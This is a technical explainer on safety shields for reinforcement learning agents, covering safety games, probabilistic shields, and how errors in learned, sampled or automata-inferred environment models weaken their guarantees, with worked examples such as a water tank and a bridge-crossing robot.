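# Safety shields built from learned, sampled or approximate environment models

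## What a shield is and why it depends on an environment model

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives the next state and a number called the reward. Over many episodes, it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. But the agent learns from a penalty for crashing only after it has crashed, and even full training doesn't guarantee that it will never crash again.

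A shield is a separate component that blocks an agent's unsafe actions before they take effect. In each state, it allows only the actions that are safe enough according to a model of the environment. Designers compute the shield from this model and a formal statement of what must never happen. The computation doesn't use the reward, so the agent can learn any task within the allowed actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning from earlier work on enforcing rules on running systems. Its method assumes that a trustworthy model of the environment already exists. Often there isn't one, and the model has to come from recorded data, a simulator or a neural network.

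### Environments, policies and specifications

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For each state and action, these probabilities sum to one and don't depend on earlier states or actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action available in a state. An MDP and a policy together produce runs, which are alternating sequences of states and actions.

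Designers usually write the safety specification in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step", so "never enter a pit" becomes G(not pit). Shields mostly handle the safety formulas of this logic. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which a formula is a safety formula if every run that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, after which every possible continuation also violates it. "The robot eventually reaches the exit" is not a safety formula, because at any finite point the robot might still get there.

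Every safety formula has a finite automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes. The automaton reads the run step by step and is always in one of finitely many states. The automaton for the pit needs two states, "no pit so far" and "violated", and no transition leads back from the second. Rules that depend on more of the run's history need more states. In one of the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so the automaton has to count those steps. Pairing each environment state with each automaton state gives a larger model in which violating the formula means reaching a bad state.

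The environment model can be far smaller than the full environment. A safety abstraction maps each full state to only the features that matter for safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) uses the arcade game Pac-Man, where whether the player gets caught depends on the ghosts' positions and not on the remaining dots. Leaving out the dots cut the model of one maze from about 10^50 states to about 10^12. However, a designer has to choose the features, and the shield cannot react to any that the designer leaves out.

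### The safety game

The stricter of the two standard constructions uses only the transition graph, which records the possible next states after each action, and ignores their probabilities. It treats the environment as an opponent in a game. The agent picks an action, the opponent picks any of the possible next states, and the agent loses if the game ever reaches a bad state. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still avoid bad states forever afterward, whatever the environment does.

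*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a computation that works backwards from the set of bad states. It repeatedly adds every state in which each of the agent's actions has at least one possible outcome already in the set, until there are no more states to add. The states outside the final set form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in that region. The running time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

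One example is a delivery drone beside a building, with wind from the southwest. Whether the drone flies north or east, the wind may push it into the wall, so the cell it occupies counts as dangerous before any collision. The same reasoning can then be applied backward to mark as dangerous the cells from which the drone might drift into that one. A shield uses this method to make a car brake well before it reaches a cliff edge.

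The drawback of ignoring probabilities is that a one-in-a-million gust counts as much as a daily one. In some environments, no action is safe under every possible outcome, and a designer who accepts a small risk needs a model that includes probabilities.

### The probabilistic shield

A probabilistic shield gives each action a safety value, a term that *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) uses for the highest probability of staying safe that is still achievable after taking the action. The calculation looks a fixed number of steps ahead, the horizon h. Write V_h(s) for the best achievable probability of avoiding bad states for h steps from state s. It is 0 in a bad state, and V_0(s) is 1 in any other. For the remaining cases:

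Q_h(s, a) = sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) · V_{h−1}(s′)

V_h(s) = the largest Q_h(s, a) over all actions a

Q_h(s, a) is the safety value of action a in state s. Given a risk threshold θ, the shield allows the action if Q_h(s, a) is at least 1 − θ. Software called a probabilistic model checker computes these values for all states, working up from h = 0.

When no action passes, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows every action whose safety value is within a set margin of the best one. Jansen and colleagues had used a relative test in every state, comparing each action with the safest one available, because a fixed limit would leave the agent with no allowed action in states where every action carries a large risk.

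They also gave two reasons for using a finite horizon. Over an unlimited future, the probability of some violation is often one whatever the agent does, and the errors of an approximate model accumulate with every step. The drawback is that the shield does not account for dangers beyond the horizon. With a horizon of ten steps, their shield raised Pac-Man's win rate during training from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the win rate stayed at zero with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded.

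The threshold also affects learning. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone in gusty wind with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. But the agents that could take some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the threshold-0 agent, which took a longer route around a building.

A shield with a threshold of 0.1 can still allow more than one run in ten to go wrong, as an example from the same article shows. In each state of a chain, action A moves forward safely, while action B moves forward with probability 0.9 and crashes with probability 0.1. The designer wants a crash probability of at most 0.1 over four steps. The shield allows B in every state because the agent could play A from then on. But an agent that plays B four times in a row crashes with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or about 0.34.

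In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved that any repair of this defect involves a trade-off. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and avoid interfering with safe agents. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability, with one harmless and one fatal action on each side. An agent that takes the fatal action on only one side still meets the limit. Once the agent has gone left, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the right, so the shield must either block some safe agents or let some unsafe ones through. Shields that do bound the risk of a whole run either block some safe agents or keep a running account of the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025)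 gives such a guarantee for a known MDP, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend it to robust MDPs, in which each transition has a set of possible probabilities.

### Restricting the choice or correcting it

The same shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Heck and colleagues give a simple way to convert each kind into the other, so the two differ mainly in how the agent learns.

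A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as input, as several common ones do. A post-shield works with any agent, including a trained one with a fixed policy, but the reward may be for an action the agent did not pick. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that was executed. Alshiekh and colleagues also considered punishing the agent for its rejected choice, and warned that with either approach the shield must stay on after training, because the learned policy can still make unsafe choices.

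Which placement leads to better learning seems to be an empirical question. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared masking, its name for restricting the choice in advance, with two kinds of correction on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. One kind replaces an unsafe action with some safe action, and the other with the closest safe action. All of them prevented violations, and the first kind of correction performed best on average over five learning algorithms. The guarantee has the same source in every variant, because each uses the same environment model.

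### The water tank

A worked example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows that dependence in plain arithmetic. A hot-water tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and when it is closed nothing does. To spare the valve, the controller must hold each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent's job is to save energy, and nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, which is why there is something to learn. The tank must never overflow or run dry. In temporal logic, with one step per second, the specification is:

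```
G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)
and G((open and X close) -> XX close and XXX close)
and G((close and X open) -> XX open and XXX open)
```

The last two lines encode the three-second rule. The specification and the flow limits contain no probabilities, so this is a safety game. Combining the specification automaton with the tank automaton gives a game with 602 states.

Solving the game gives a shield that blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93. In the worst case, the valve has to stay open for three seconds while water enters at 2 litres per second and none leaves, which adds 6 litres. Starting from 93, the level reaches 99, which is within the limit, but starting from 94 it reaches 100, which is not. Similarly, closing the valve stops the inflow for three seconds and can lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level has reached 4. A level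 of 94 is still safe, but a simple alarm at 99 litres would come too late, because the valve may then have to stay open for another two seconds.

An error in the model can make the shield unsafe even when the algorithm runs correctly. For example, an engineer might measure the inflow during a week of low water pressure and enter a maximum of 1 litre per second, when the real pipe can deliver 2. Three seconds at 1 litre per second add 3 litres, so the shield allows opening at any level up to 96. In the real tank, the level can then rise from 96 to 102, and the tank overflows. The table shows this calculation for three versions of the model, assuming no outflow.

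| Largest inflow in the model | Highest level at which the shield allows opening | Worst level in the real tank after three seconds at 2 litres per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre per second | 96 | 102 (overflow) |
| 2 litres per second | 93 | 99 |
| 3 litres per second | 90 | 96 |

If the estimate is too high, the shield restricts the agent slightly more than necessary near the top of the tank, but if it is too low, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

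### What the theorem covers

Alshiekh and colleagues define an environment model as a valid abstraction only if it permits every sequence of actions and observations that the real environment can produce. Their correctness proof shows that a violation can occur only after the environment has done something the model rules out, so the guarantee applies to the real system only if the model covers the real behaviour.

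If that condition fails and the environment does something outside the model, the game moves to what the paper calls a "paradise state", in which the agent has permanently won. This convention is sensible for solving the game, because no shield can guarantee safety in an environment it wasn't built for. But every action from a paradise state counts as winning. If the water in the tank rises by 2 litres in a second when the model permits only 1, a shield that follows the construction exactly will stop blocking any actions.

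For a probabilistic shield, coverage requires correct probabilities as well as a complete list of possible next states. If action B in the chain above crashes with probability 0.2 but the model has 0.1, the shield keeps allowing it at twice the accepted risk. Perception can also introduce errors. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a camera has recognised the obstacle.

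Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that over-approximates the real system, including whatever its builders are unsure about, and they consider provably safe methods inapplicable without one. But Brorholt and colleagues note that typical applications of reinforcement learning come without a known MDP. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) released software that automates most other parts of shielding, but in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* they still call building faithful models "a formidable challenge". Their library avoids this challenge only for its own grid worlds, where it generates the model directly from the environment.

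Even the Pac-Man shield was built from an estimate of the ghosts' behaviour rather than from the game's code. Jansen and colleagues watched the ghosts in small mazes, counted how often each one took each turn, and used the frequencies as the MDP's transition probabilities.

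## Deciding what must be learned and what guarantee to ask for

Jansen and colleagues only needed to count the ghosts' turns because they already had a map of the maze, which showed every corridor a ghost could take from every junction. Only the probabilities were missing. Someone building a shield for a warehouse robot may know less than that, and may have only last year's logs to learn from. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) treats what the designer knows and what data the designer can collect as two independent matters. Together they limit the guarantee a shield can have, so it makes sense to establish both before choosing an algorithm.

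### What is unknown

The designer has the least to learn in the case the literature calls "grey box", where the transition graph is known but the probabilities are not. This fits a system whose engineers can list what happens when a sensor drops a reading but don't know how often it drops one. The method in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) needs slightly less than the full graph, only the number of possible next states for each action. Once that many different next states have been observed, the list is complete.

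In the "black box" case the designer doesn't know the graph either. Samples alone cannot reveal all of it, because a transition that never occurred in a million tries may still have a probability of one in a billion. The usual substitute for knowing the graph is p_min, a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. After enough samples of an action, any transition at least that likely will very probably have appeared. Ashok and colleagues consider this a light assumption in many applications, since chemists, for example, typically know bounds on reaction rates. For a rare hardware fault, nobody may be able to justify such a bound, and listing the possible transitions by hand may be easier.

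The problem is harder still when the designer doesn't know the states. The methods that Kueffner and colleagues survey all assume that the system's exact state and the actions available in it are visible. If a robot's log records its position but not whether the floor is wet, two different situations look identical, and counting cannot separate them. The method in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) starts without a model. It infers an automaton from the inputs and outputs observed during training and keeps rebuilding the shield from it, so the shield blocks only actions that the current automaton marks as unsafe.

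### What data the designer can collect

The most convenient source of samples is a simulator that can start in any state. It can sample rarely visited states as easily as common ones, and it has to reproduce only the safety abstraction. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used such a simulator to draw between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair.

Many systems can be sampled only by running episodes from a fixed start. If one episode in 10,000 reaches the cell next to a cliff, collecting a hundred samples of an action there takes about a million episodes. When the episodes come from the real system, collecting them is also dangerous. For this reason, Brorholt and colleagues update the shield during training rather than training freely first, then learning a model from the data and building the shield last.

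A designer working from a fixed dataset cannot choose which actions it contains. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes a shield from such data, given the transition graph and a list of the unsafe states. It builds an interval MDP, a model that gives each transition probability as an interval instead of a single value. On four benchmarks, the shield in most cases kept the learning algorithm from producing an unsafe policy, and it helped most when data were scarce. But the intervals stay wide where the data-collecting policy rarely went. Kueffner and colleagues point out that bounds from a fixed dataset can be correct but too far apart to be useful.

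### The guarantees on offer

A guarantee is certain if it always holds when its assumptions do. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is a bound that holds with a stated confidence over the random data, such as "with 95% confidence, the risk is at most 5%". In this example, the system takes a risk of up to 5% whenever it runs, and there is a separate 5% chance that the data were misleading and the bound is wrong.

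Statistical model checking can also estimate the risk directly from many runs of the complete system. If the policy is fixed, this needs no transition probabilities, but the result covers only that policy under the tested conditions. A guarantee in the limit is weaker because it ensures only that the model converges to the truth as data accumulate indefinitely, without bounding its error at any particular time.

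| What the designer knows | Access | Strongest guarantee | Assumption it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transition graph | None needed | Certain: no violation ever | The graph contains every transition that can really happen, and a safe action exists under all of them |
| The exact MDP | None needed | Certain limit on the risk of a run | The probabilities are exact, and the shield limits the risk of whole runs |
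| The graph, not the probabilities | Simulator that can start in any state | PAC, as tight as the designer can afford | The graph is complete and the simulator matches reality |
| The graph, not the probabilities | Episodes from a fixed start | PAC, tight only where the episodes go | The graph is complete, and someone accepts the risk of collecting data |
| The graph, not the probabilities | Fixed dataset | PAC, possibly too loose to use | The graph is complete, and the environment has not changed since the recording |
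| The states and p_min, not the graph | Simulator or episodes | PAC | No real transition is rarer than p_min |
| The states only | Simulator or episodes | PAC for a finite horizon, in the limit for an unlimited one | For the limit, sampling of every action never stops |
| A fixed policy with its shield | Runs of the complete system | Statistical, for the tested policy | Operation resembles the tests |
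| Not even the states | Recorded observations | None | No assumption about the probabilities helps until the designer has identified the states |

All the PAC entries also assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed. The amount of data they need varies enormously. According to Ashok and colleagues, an earlier method that used only p_min needed simulations longer than the age of the universe for a system with 12 states, while their own method often gave reasonably precise results within minutes.

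Using observed frequencies as the probabilities, as in the Pac-Man shield, gives a guarantee only in the limit of infinite data. In the experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shields built from such point estimates often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, while shields built from intervals met it. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated for three random seeds, so the measured safety rates are rough.

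### Three kinds of model error

A transition probability can be wrong. For example, the model may have a ghost turning left 25% of the time when the true rate is 30%. More samples reduce this error.

A transition can also be missing from the model altogether. More samples make this less likely but never rule it out.

The third error comes from an abstraction that merges states with different risks, and more data do not correct it. Suppose a robot that brakes late fails to stop with probability 0.001 on a dry floor and 0.2 on a wet one, and the model has no feature for wetness. If 5% of the recorded late braking took place on wet floors, the observed failure frequency converges to 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.011. A shield with a risk threshold of 0.05 then allows late braking on wet floors, where the risk is four times the threshold. A confidence interval does not reveal the error,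 because it narrows around 0.011, which is not the risk on either floor. The average also shifts if the trained agent drives on wet floors more often than the agent in the recorded data did.

Merging is acceptable when the merged states behave almost alike. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) gives a precise condition for systems without a choice of actions. Any two states in a group must have the same labels, such as "collision", and their probabilities of moving into any given set of groups must differ by at most a small number e. This limits the error over several steps, as derived two headings below.

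In a weather example, dividing humidity into 1,000 bands gave a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days within three days, compared with the exact value of 0.3658.

A weaker test in the literature can fail badly. Bian and Abate construct a row of states in which each state behaves almost like its neighbour, but the two ends behave in opposite ways. The weaker test puts the whole row in one group. It therefore treats two starting states as similar even though one reaches the target within two steps with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. If the target is a crash, the merged model is worthless. If the designer can bound the error from merging, the intervals can account for it, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

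### Which way the error points

As with the inflow of the water tank, an error in one direction reduces the reward somewhat, and an error in the other breaks the guarantee. When the model contains intervals, the designer can choose which error to risk. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk is between 10% and 30%, in an application that accepts up to 20%. The shield blocks the action if it uses the upper end of the interval and allows it if it uses the lower end.

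Wrongly blocking an action is also a longer-lasting error than wrongly allowing one, because the agent never tries the blocked action and so collects no data to correct the mistake. If the shield wrongly allows an action, the agent tries it and the failures enter the data, so the estimate improves, but only after the agent has failed. In the extreme, a shield that wrongly blocks actions stops exploration entirely. With too few samples, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could not build an interval-based shield for a slippery version of Pac-Man, because no policy met the safety requirement in the worst case.

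The probabilities of an action's possible next states must sum to one, so a designer cannot make a model cautious by rounding them all up. Raising the probability of one next state lowers that of another, and which change is cautious depends on which state is riskier. Galesloot and colleagues observe that the worst case can therefore lie at the upper end of some probability intervals and the lower end of others.

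Random errors do not average out either, because the shield's calculation uses the action with the highest estimated safety in each state, and that estimate tends to be too high. Suppose two actions both have a true safety value of 0.9, and each estimate is independently 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is 0.95 three times out of four, so the state's estimated value is 0.925 on average.

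### How one-step errors add up

A designer may know that the model's one-step predictions are accurate to within 0.1% and want to know what this implies for a whole run. The simulation lemma connects the two. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to work on exploration by Kearns and Singh.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It equals one minus their overlap, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Let T be the real transition function and M the model's. If the distance is at most e for every state and action, then

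sum over s′ of min(T(s, a, s′), M(s, a, s′)) ≥ 1 − e

Now let the same policy act for H steps in both environments. The probability of any particular run is a product of the policy's action probabilities, which are the same in both, and H transition probabilities. The smaller of two such products is at least as large as the product of the smaller factors. Summing over all runs, starting with the last step, gives a factor of at least 1 − e for each step. The two distributions over whole runs therefore overlap by at least (1 − e)^H, and for any event within H steps

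|real probability − model probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H ≤ He

Suppose the two environments run side by side, with their random outcomes coupled to match as often as possible. They diverge with probability at most e at each step, so they stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H. Adding up the per-step probabilities gives a simpler upper bound, He, on the probability that they ever diverge. Lobel and Parr use this overlap argument to bound errors in expected reward. Their error measure is twice the total variation distance, so e appears in their formulas as half of that measure.

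For e = 0.001, the bounds are:

| Steps H | 1 − (1 − e)^H | He |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 10,000 | more than 0.999 | 10 |

If the model's estimate of the risk of a crash within 100 steps is 5%, the real risk may be as high as 14.5%. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes, and over that many steps the bound allows the real risk to differ from the estimate by up to 63 percentage points. Over 10,000 steps, the bound rules out almost no value of the real risk.

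The bound holds for every policy, including the safest one, so it also holds for the safety values from which a shield is computed. A cautious designer could add the gap to the required safety value. With a risk threshold of 0.05 and a horizon of 10, an action would then need a value of 0.96 in the model instead of 0.95. With a horizon of 100, it would need 1.045, which no action can reach. Reducing the gap at 100 steps to 0.01 requires an e of about 0.0001, and therefore roughly a hundred times as much data, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

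No proof can improve the bound in general. Bian and Abate give one system that fails with probability e at every step and another that never fails, and their probabilities of failing within H steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − e)^H. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from similar results that progress has to come from how the model is trained.

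For most models, though, the bound is far too pessimistic, because it counts every wrongly predicted next state as a possible violation, even when the model has only confused two equally safe positions. Interval calculations can be much tighter because they track how errors propagate through the particular model. Bounds for neural latent models start from the same inequality, but e is hard to establish for these models.

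### One missing transition

Suppose a delivery robot can either wait or cross a narrow bridge, and it falls off with probability 0.001 on each crossing. The designer records 500 crossings and sees no falls, which has a probability of about 61%. In the transition graph built from this log, crossing always leads to the far side. The safety game therefore contains no way to fall, so the shield allows every crossing and the computed probability of staying safe is 1. Over 1,000 crossings, the real robot has about a 63% chance of falling.

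Adding the one missing transition reverses the result, and the shield blocks crossing altogether. Over an unlimited horizon, a robot that keeps crossing will fall with probability 1, while the learned model gives a probability of 0. Kueffner and colleagues use the same kind of jump in probability to explain why no PAC guarantee is possible in general for an unlimited horizon when neither the graph nor p_min is known.

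A finite horizon limits how far the real risk can exceed the risk in the model. The model's one-step error on the bridge is 0.001, so over ten crossings the real risk is at most 0.01 higher than in the model. Many samples of an action can show that its unseen transitions are rare, and rare transitions can add only a little risk over a few steps.

A defensible p_min also helps. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, about 3,000 crossings without a fall reduce the chance of having missed a possible fall to below 5%. A larger model needs more samples per action because the 5% is divided among all its actions. But if the real probability of falling is 0.0001, the assumption is false and 3,000 crossings will probably miss it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that without such an assumption, no number of samples can prove a transition absent. A designer who wants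 certainty has to add the possible fall to the graph by hand, even if it has never been logged.

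## Learning a finite model from recorded traces

A designer can add a missing transition, such as a fall, to a graph by hand only if the graph already has states to connect, and sometimes it has none. In one version of the "Office World" in *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* (2022), for example, an agent sees only the number of the room it is in, so many positions look identical. Automata learning methods infer the states as well as the transitions. They treat two histories as leading to the same state if everything that can follow is the same after both.

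Passive automata learning builds a finite model from a fixed set of traces, which are recorded sequences of actions and observations. Two papers from 2022 first built shields from such models. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, by Masaki Waga and colleagues, covers deterministic environments. *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, by Martin Tappler, Stefan Pranger and colleagues, covers environments with random outcomes. Both methods repeatedly train the agent, learn a model from all the traces so far and compute a new shield from that model.

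### From a prefix tree to a model

Take a robot on a platform with two positions, an inner one, where it starts, and one at the edge. It can move in or out. Moving out from the edge makes it fall, and moving in from the inner position has no effect. The log doesn't contain the position, only "ok" or "fall" after each action. It holds three traces:

1. in/ok, out/ok, out/fall
2. out/ok, in/ok, out/ok
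3. out/ok, out/fall

Waga and colleagues adapted RPNI ("regular positive and negative inference"), an algorithm from 1993. RPNI first turns the log into a prefix tree, with one node for each distinct beginning of a trace. Traces 2 and 3 both begin with out/ok, so they share node D.

```
start
 |-- in/ok --> A -- out/ok --> B -- out/fall --> C
 |-- out/ok --> D
                |-- in/ok --> E -- out/ok --> F
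                |-- out/fall --> G
```

The tree reproduces only the traces in the log. To generalise beyond them, RPNI merges nodes using what von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, call the red-blue framework. Red nodes are confirmed states, and at first only the start node is red. Blue nodes are the non-red nodes directly after a red one. RPNI takes a blue node and merges it with a red one if the merged model contradicts no trace. If every such merge contradicts a trace, the blue node turns red.

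In the example, RPNI first compares A with the start. Both continue with out/ok, to B and D, so merging them also merges B and D. B and D both continue with out/fall, so there is no contradiction, and "in" becomes a loop at the start. RPNI then compares D with the start. Moving out gives "ok" at the start and "fall" at D, so D becomes a second state. E is compatible with the start, and merging them also merges F with D. The nodes after a fall have no continuation, so RPNI merges them with the start too. This is harmless because the fall has already violated the specification.

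| State | Move in | Move out |
|---|---|---|
| Start, A, E (inner position) | ok, stays inside | ok, goes to the edge |
| D, B, F (edge) | ok, goes inside | fall |

The algorithm has recovered both positions, although the log did not record them. A shield computed from this model blocks moving out at the edge, including at the end of trace 2, where the robot had not yet tried another move out. Waga and colleagues want this ability to block an action in a situation where that action has not yet failed.

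RPNI requires that the same inputs always produce the same observations. Waga and colleagues accommodate some randomness by recording it as a second input. In their version of the water tank, each input consists of the valve command and that second's inflow and outflow. The observation gives the level only as low, safe or high, so the learner must infer the exact level from the history. If something random affects the outcome and the log doesn't record it, two traces can have the same inputs but different observations, and the method no longer applies.

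### How much evidence a merge needs

RPNI merges two states unless the recorded traces conflict with the merge, and early in training few traces do. Suppose the robot starts at the edge instead, and the log holds only "out/fall" and "in/ok, in/ok". After one step in, the robot is in the inner position, where moving out is safe, but no trace records this. The only action recorded in both the start state and the next state is "in", and it has the same result in both, so RPNI merges them into a single state in which moving out always ends in a fall. The shield then never allows moving out, so the agent never collects the trace that would show the model is wrong.

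Waga and colleagues therefore changed the rule. Their variant merges two nodes only if both have a recorded path over the same sequence of inputs and observations, and this sequence is longer than a threshold called MinDepth. With a threshold of 1, the two nodes in the example stay apart, because they have only one step in common. For a maximum episode length E and a mean length so far of L, the threshold is

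MinDepth = the smaller of ⌈E − L⌉ / L and 5

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In their self-driving task, an episode lasts at most 45 steps. While the car crashes after 5 steps on average, the first term is 8, so the threshold is 5. At an average of 15 steps it is 2, and at 40 steps it is 0.125, so one shared step is enough. Merging becomes bolder as the agent survives longer.

The rule is a heuristic, and Waga and colleagues leave further study of it to future work. It measures the length of the shared evidence, but not whether that evidence concerns the dangerous action. If the robot that starts at the edge moves inward seven times in a row, the start and the next node share six steps. That exceeds the largest possible threshold, although the log contains no attempt to move outward from the inner position.

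The rule draws on an older method, evidence-driven state merging, which instead uses the evidence to rank merges. Von Berg and Aichernig explain that this method scores each possible merge by the number of comparisons that support it and carries out the highest-scoring merge first. Plain RPNI accepts the first merge that fits, without scoring.

### Merging when outcomes are random

In a slippery environment, the same action can succeed once and fail the next time, so a single contradiction no longer proves that two nodes are different states. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) introduced IOAlergia for this case, and Tappler, Pranger and colleagues use it for their shields. IOAlergia builds the same kind of tree but also counts how many traces pass along each edge. At the end, it divides the counts by their totals to get the transition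 probabilities of an MDP.

IOAlergia merges two nodes if they carry the same observation and pass a statistical test for every action and every possible next observation. Suppose the observation followed the action in f₁ of n₁ cases at one node and in f₂ of n₂ cases at the other. The nodes pass if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ ln(2/ε))

The test then repeats on each pair of successors, down the tree. A node with no data for an action passes automatically. The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. With ε = 0.05, the default in AALpy, the open-source library that von Berg and Aichernig extended, the test is quite permissive:

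| Records of the action at each node | Differences in frequency that still pass |
|---|---|
| 7 | all of them |
| 100 | below 0.27 |
| 1,000 | below 0.086 |
| 10,000 | below 0.027 |

With seven records at each node, the test passes even if the action crashed every time at one node and never at the other. Nodes deep in the tree normally have few records, because every distinct history has its own node. If an agent picks among four actions at random for 30,000 episodes, a node five steps from the start has at most about 29 visits, or about seven for each action.

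A wrong merge can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose a warehouse robot's log records the same observation, "aisle", on dry floor and just after the washing bay. Late braking failed 0 times in 1,000 on the dry floor and 3 times in 10 after the bay. The failure rates differ by 0.3, which is below the test's limit of 0.47, so IOAlergia merges the nodes. The pooled estimate is 3 failures in 1,010, or about 0.3%, so a shield with a risk threshold of 5% allows late braking in both places. If the failure rate after the bay stayed at 30%, the test would separate the nodes after about 28 records from there.

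The parameter ε limits only the probability of the opposite error, keeping two nodes apart that are really the same state. That error means learning requires more data, but it does not hide a danger. A smaller ε makes the test easier to pass, so more nodes are merged. Mao and colleagues chose ε by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that balances how well a model fits the data against its size. Someone building a shield has reason to prefer a larger ε than this score suggests, because a missed crash counts no more in the score than any other prediction error.

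### When the observations hide something

IOAlergia can only produce deterministic labelled MDPs, in which the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. A shield needs this property to keep track of the current state. If the real environment lacks it, IOAlergia learns a deterministic approximation, often with more states than the original, according to *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021).

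Mao and colleagues tested both cases on a simulated slot machine with three reels, where the player chooses which reel to spin. The first version, which satisfied the condition, had 437 states with four spins. IOAlergia found 436 of them from about 5,800 sequences and all 437 from about 23,000. In the second version, one reel had two bar symbols that looked identical but changed the odds on the other reels. The learned models still gave good estimates of the best and worst chances of winning each prize over a whole game. But in two situations where the player already had two bars, the true chance of getting a third on the next spin was 0.30, and the learned models gave values between 0.03 and 0.09. In another, the true chance was 0.04, and the models gave 0.06 to 0.09.

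If three bars stood for a crash, a shield with a risk threshold of 0.1 would allow a spin with three times that risk. A shield depends on the values of individual states, so the good estimates for the whole game would not reveal this problem.

A safety abstraction can create the same problem in an environment that is otherwise fully observable. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues give the learner only the terrain of a tile and the directions in which a neighbouring tile is a pit. Several tiles then look the same, and the learner has to tell them apart by the history that led to each one. In their three smallest mazes with walls, the learned models were slightly larger than the mazes.

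### Actions that nobody has tried

A learned model has gaps wherever the agent never tried an action, and the shield must treat these actions as either safe or unsafe. The usual safety game blocks them because the model contains no way to stay safe afterward. During training, this would stop the agent from exploring.

Waga and colleagues send every undefined transition to an extra state that counts as safe. The shield still blocks an action if any recorded response of the environment to it leads to a violation. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues instead loop each undefined transition back to the state where it starts, assuming that an action with an unknown effect doesn't change how safe the situation is.

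The loop gives an untried action a safety value of 1, because in the model the agent can repeat that action forever without reaching a bad state. Suppose a state has three tried actions with safety values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and a fourth that is untried. The shield blocks every action whose value is below 0.95 times the best one, so it blocks all three tried actions and forces the agent to take the untried one. Because the state's best action has a value of 1, the shield also treats the whole state as perfectly safe when it rates the actions that lead there.

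No transition leads out of Waga's extra state, so after one untried action the shield blocks nothing more until the episode ends. The state is like the "paradise state" of Alshiekh and colleagues, except that the agent can enter it by choice.

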